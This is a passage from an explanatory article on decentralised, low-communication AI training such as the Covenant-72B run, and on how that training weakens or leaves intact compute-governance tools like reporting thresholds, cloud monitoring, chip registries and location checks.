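Covenant-72B is slightly ahead on MMLU and behind on HellaSwag. It is clearly a working model of the same class, which is impressive for a model trained over ordinary internet connections. But we can't tell from this comparison how much SparseLoCo reduced quality, if at all, because the models also differ in their training text, token counts, tokenizers and training recipes. Covenant's training ended with a selected mix that included instructions, code and mathematics, which might have raised its MMLU score. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, and suggest that differences in data and recipe explain why their model trails on some tests. Those differences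 could equally mask a loss of quality from the infrequent, compressed exchanges. Measuring that loss would require training the same model on the same text in a single datacenter.

People with smaller machines have other ways to take part. Pluralis Research splits the model between computers, so that no contributor needs to hold all of it, and has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on a volunteer network. Reinforcement learning is also easier to distribute than initial training, because much of the work is generating answers for the model to learn from, which computers can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights.

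### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of frontier runs was growing about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold every year and close in five to five and a half years, around 2031.

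Covenant-72B falls below that trend. At 20-fold growth a year, training compute should have risen eightfold from INTELLECT-1's level in about eight months, but it took well over a year. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year over the same period, the gap between decentralised and frontier training hardly changed. Two runs are limited evidence, but they give no sign that decentralised training is catching up. Epoch AI also estimates that a gigawatt-scale site could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 6,000 times what Covenant-72B used.

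Slow connections probably won't stop decentralised projects from growing. Epoch AI estimates that if INTELLECT-1 had used later techniques to send 4 bits per number instead of 8, and only a quarter of the numbers, its traffic would have fallen eightfold, allowing a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so such a run would use 64 times the compute. Streaming could allow another fourfold increase in compute, to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has tested all these techniques together at that scale.

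Finding enough chips is harder. Epoch AI points to Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network, whose participants earn money, has equipment worth around $30 billion, roughly the price of a gigawatt-scale AI datacenter. These examples suggest that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but Epoch AI doubts that they will reach the frontier this decade. Covenant had trouble recruiting even at its modest size. Partway through the run, it had fewer contributors than planned, so the team had to lengthen the training schedule to reach its target number of tokens.

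## Which parts of compute governance does low-communication training weaken, and which still hold?

The largest training runs already span several datacenters, but a single well-known company directs each of them. Decentralised runs, which many contributors share, have so far used about a thousandth as much compute or less. The two kinds of run cause regulators different problems, and the assumptions behind compute governance hold much better for runs directed by one company than for decentralised ones.

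### Do large runs still need large, visible sites?

A rich company could spread a frontier training run over much of the eastern United States without using DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre fibre-optic network would connect the sites. The run would train a model with 72 trillion weights in about 100 days and use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, around 100 times as much as training Grok 4 did.

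The method is ordinary data parallelism, with an exchange at every step. Epoch AI assumes very large batches, of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs only about 1.8 million updates:

100 days ÷ 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

At 6 million gigabits per second, the sites can exchange their gradients in about 0.22 seconds, including 0.024 seconds for light to travel through the fibre. Even if every chip sat idle during each exchange, the run would take at most five days longer than in a single datacenter.

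That link speed is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but a developer on this scale could easily afford it. Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at $410 million, including $290 million for laying the fibre. This is under 1% of the roughly $90 billion cost of building the datacenters, and their servers would cost another $150 billion.

Governments would have little trouble finding these sites. Even the smallest draws 300 megawatts, and 100-megawatt datacenters were still rare in 2023. By Epoch AI's figures, the smallest site would provide about 3% of the run's 2 × 10^22 operations per second, or roughly 6 × 10^20. That is several times the reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked order. Although the order counted each datacenter separately, it would have covered all 23 sites.

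Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus anyway, as long as they can get enough power for it. More sites mean more permits and more things that can fail, and a future training method might need faster links than a spread-out network has.

In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported a similar view from two compute governance researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They argued that only around a dozen companies own enough datacenters to train a frontier model, even if they spread the training across many sites. They also argued that each site would still be too big to keep secret, as would the work of laying cables between sites. According to the article, this could change mainly because of reinforcement learning, which needs less communication and might eventually make both the big sites and the cables unnecessary.

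Low-communication training already weakens the part of this argument about cables. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model over links slow enough that existing internet connections can often match them. It weakens the part about buildings less, because a frontier run needs just as much electricity when its chips are far apart.

Decentralised training may involve no large site. A contributor to Covenant-72B needed only one machine, which no satellite image would reveal. But a project that recruits strangers has to advertise, so a regulator can learn about it from its website. A developer who secretly uses chips in many places is harder to detect. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Rahman (2026) argues that developers could organise their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring, and that regulators should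 design their rules to detect this.

### Who has to report, and who would know if they didn't?

A cluster-reporting rule would miss a decentralised run, because no contributor owns enough chips to have to report. This matters little at present, because the runs it would miss are smaller than those it was meant to cover. Covenant-72B used roughly 160 chips, far below the 2023 threshold of about 100,000.

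Low-communication training could matter more for compute governance later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips and finds that most assume frontier training happens in identifiable, centralised datacenters. Ansari calls this assumption "increasingly fragile" and thinks frontier runs could become harder to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Whether it will is very uncertain. Ansari's main example is models with 10 billion weights. Covenant-72B shows that the methods have since scaled further, but the gap in compute between decentralised and frontier runs has hardly changed.

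Laws that set training-compute thresholds still apply wherever the chips are, but they rely on developers to report their own totals. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check these figures. Spreading chips across sites changes nothing for developers that report honestly, but it makes false reports harder to detect.

Decentralised runs also make it unclear who should do the reporting. A volunteer network could pass California's training threshold without any member having enough revenue to trigger most of the duties in SB 53, even if everybody knew about the run.

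Dean Ball, a policy analyst, made a broader case against training thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* in autumn 2024. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. If lawmakers raise the threshold to spare those companies, it misses capable models, because developers also learn to do more with less compute. For example, Ball wrote that 18 months after GPT-4 came out, models with 8 billion weights matched the original on key benchmarks. Training thresholds also don't count the extra computing that reasoning models can do after training to improve their answers.

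Most of this argument does not depend on DiLoCo. Decentralised training also lets developers split a run so that no single facility handles a suspicious amount of compute. That undermines rules that measure compute at each facility, but a law that counts the run's total compute still applies. Ball himself accepted that thresholds were a reasonable temporary way to get the few largest AI companies to talk to the government.

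### What a cloud provider can see

If a developer rents all its chips from one cloud provider, that provider can add up the compute used, even if the chips are in several datacenters. If it rents from several providers, each sees only part of the run. Kryś and colleagues call deliberately splitting a run this way "compute structuring", a term adapted from finance, where people split up transactions to avoid anti-money-laundering rules.

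DiLoCo makes this more feasible because it lets the parts of a run work separately for longer. When Ball wrote, he didn't know whether developers could split training across datacenters with different owners, or across different kinds of chip. Covenant-72B has since been trained on machines from different owners, and Google has trained across two generations of its chips, though both runs were far below frontier scale. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try compute structuring.

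Providers can use signals such as power consumption and network traffic to recognise AI training. Ansari cites software that did this with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But researchers haven't systematically tested the software against customers who try to fool it, and its accuracy falls when a run spans several providers. For such runs, Heim and Pilz propose that governments have providers share information with each other.

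### Is there still one place to stop a run?

For multi-site training there is. A government can order the company to stop, and the company controls every site.

Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about peer-to-peer networks, in which participants' computers coordinate directly. If some drop out, the others reorganise and continue, so nobody can switch off the whole run. DiLoCo suits such networks because it works almost as well when islands often lose their updates. Engineers want this resilience because hardware breaks, but it would also help a run survive if a regulator shut down some contributors.

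No project had fully removed central control when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025. Covenant-72B had an open network of contributors, but one team set its training schedule. A government could have ordered that team to stop, although someone else might have been able to continue the run.

Stopping a run also achieves little after the organisers have published the model. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to help spread advanced capabilities, especially if the companies that now release their models' weights stop doing so. They suggest judging decentralised training by its "marginal risk", meaning how much danger it adds to what already exists. By that standard, Covenant-72B is not alarming, because people could already download a model about as good. Its scores are close to those of LLaMA-2-70B, whose weights Meta released in 2023.

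### Chips are still scarce

DiLoCo gives developers more choice about where to put their chips, but it doesn't reduce the number they need. It may increase that number, since training across many separate clusters tends to use compute less efficiently. Large companies can also adopt any improvement that decentralised projects discover, and they can afford far more hardware. Very fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, according to Kryś and colleagues.

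The chip supply chain is as concentrated as before. According to Ansari, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors as of 2023. Export controls therefore still limit how much AI training a country can do, and Kryś and colleagues don't expect low-communication training to change that in the foreseeable future. China's heavy investment in its own chip industry is a bigger threat to these controls. It also puts time pressure on proposals to build monitoring into chips. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

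Low-communication training makes one proposed control much less effective. The US Commerce Department once asked for comments on limiting how fast AI chips can communicate outside an approved group, to prevent buyers from combining them into large clusters. The limit would seriously hinder data parallelism, but it would hinder DiLoCo much less because DiLoCo exchanges data hundreds of times less often.

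### The case for decentralised training

Many people who build decentralised systems want advanced AI that no company or government controls, which is exactly what worries regulators. Kryś and colleagues take this aim seriously. Cheap, collectively owned models could make people less dependent on a few companies. Owners of private data could contribute to training without handing the data over, and countries could cooperate on a model while keeping their data at home.

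Universities might benefit too. Ball notes that most have at best a few hundred AI chips for all their researchers, and several universities could do much more by pooling theirs. Strict monitoring of small clusters would burden these users most. Ansari adds that governments could abuse monitoring systems and large AI companies could influence the rules to keep out competitors.

So far, decentralised training has widened access to AI training less than its supporters hope. Even the Covenant run was open only to people with eight high-end Nvidia chips. And if large companies use the same methods to get around their power shortages, as Kryś and colleagues expect, the technology could strengthen their lead.

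### What could regulators do?

The simplest response to multi-site training is to monitor companies instead of training runs or buildings. Heim and Pilz think governments could easily track the largest technology companies' chip purchases, even if the chips are spread across many datacenters. Governments would need purchase records from chipmakers and cloud companies, which would show who has enough compute to train a frontier model but not what they are training. SB 53's revenue test is a small step toward company-level rules, but the law still applies only to companies that train a model above its FLOP threshold. Company-level rules would also do little about training networks that no company runs.

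Inspections could confirm that the chips in a declared datacenter match the owner's records, and Ansari considers such inspections possible with existing technology. They require trained staff and legal access, and inspectors have to know where the sites are, so they are practical for 23 large sites but much less so for hundreds of small ones.

A chip registry would help with both. It would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, from the factory until its destruction, so officials could notice if someone had accumulated many chips in small batches or if chips had disappeared. It would need a unique identity for every chip and honest reporting of resales. Ansari rates registries as "near-term", meaning they require engineering work but no fundamental research.

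Location verification would check some of those records automatically. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because signals cannot travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America, Nvidia privately told a congressman that tracking its chips was technically feasible. Timing a chip's replies could reveal that it had moved to a forbidden country, but not what it was computing or which other chips it was working with.

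Congress may soon require such checks for exports. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to make exporters of advanced AI chips either track the chips' location or keep checking inventories of them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress had not passed the package by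 then.

The bill's effect would depend on what the department chose to require. The March text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to act and lists "periodic" on-site audits as one alternative to location checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections should be unannounced so that owners can't move chips out beforehand. The March text covers only chips that are exported or already abroad, so it would make smuggling harder but wouldn't help reveal an unreported training run inside the United States.

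Nvidia has started to act before the law requires it to. Faisal reports that the company said on 30 November that it would make specialist AI cloud companies outside the US install software that can track its processors for government audits.

Customer checks by cloud providers address split runs more directly. Providers would verify who their customers are, including who ultimately owns them, and track the total computing time each one uses. Ansari describes a proposal for warnings when a customer reaches set fractions of a training threshold, which wouldn't require the provider to look at the customer's data or code. Providers would have to compare records to catch a run split between them, and someone could still use a provider in a country without such rules. Biden's revoked order called for identity checks on foreign customers, and Congress is now considering a narrower measure. Reuters'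 *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes the Remote Access Security Act, which would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in overseas datacenters. Faisal reports that by December, one of the bills intended for the defence package contained similar provisions.

Whistleblower rewards could uncover what chip and cloud records would miss, because large secret projects need staff who know what they are working on. Such a scheme needs officials who can investigate claims, money for rewards and legal protection for informants. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward and protect people who report violations of US export controls. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The bill would not cover an engineer who reported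 an undeclared training run on legally purchased chips.
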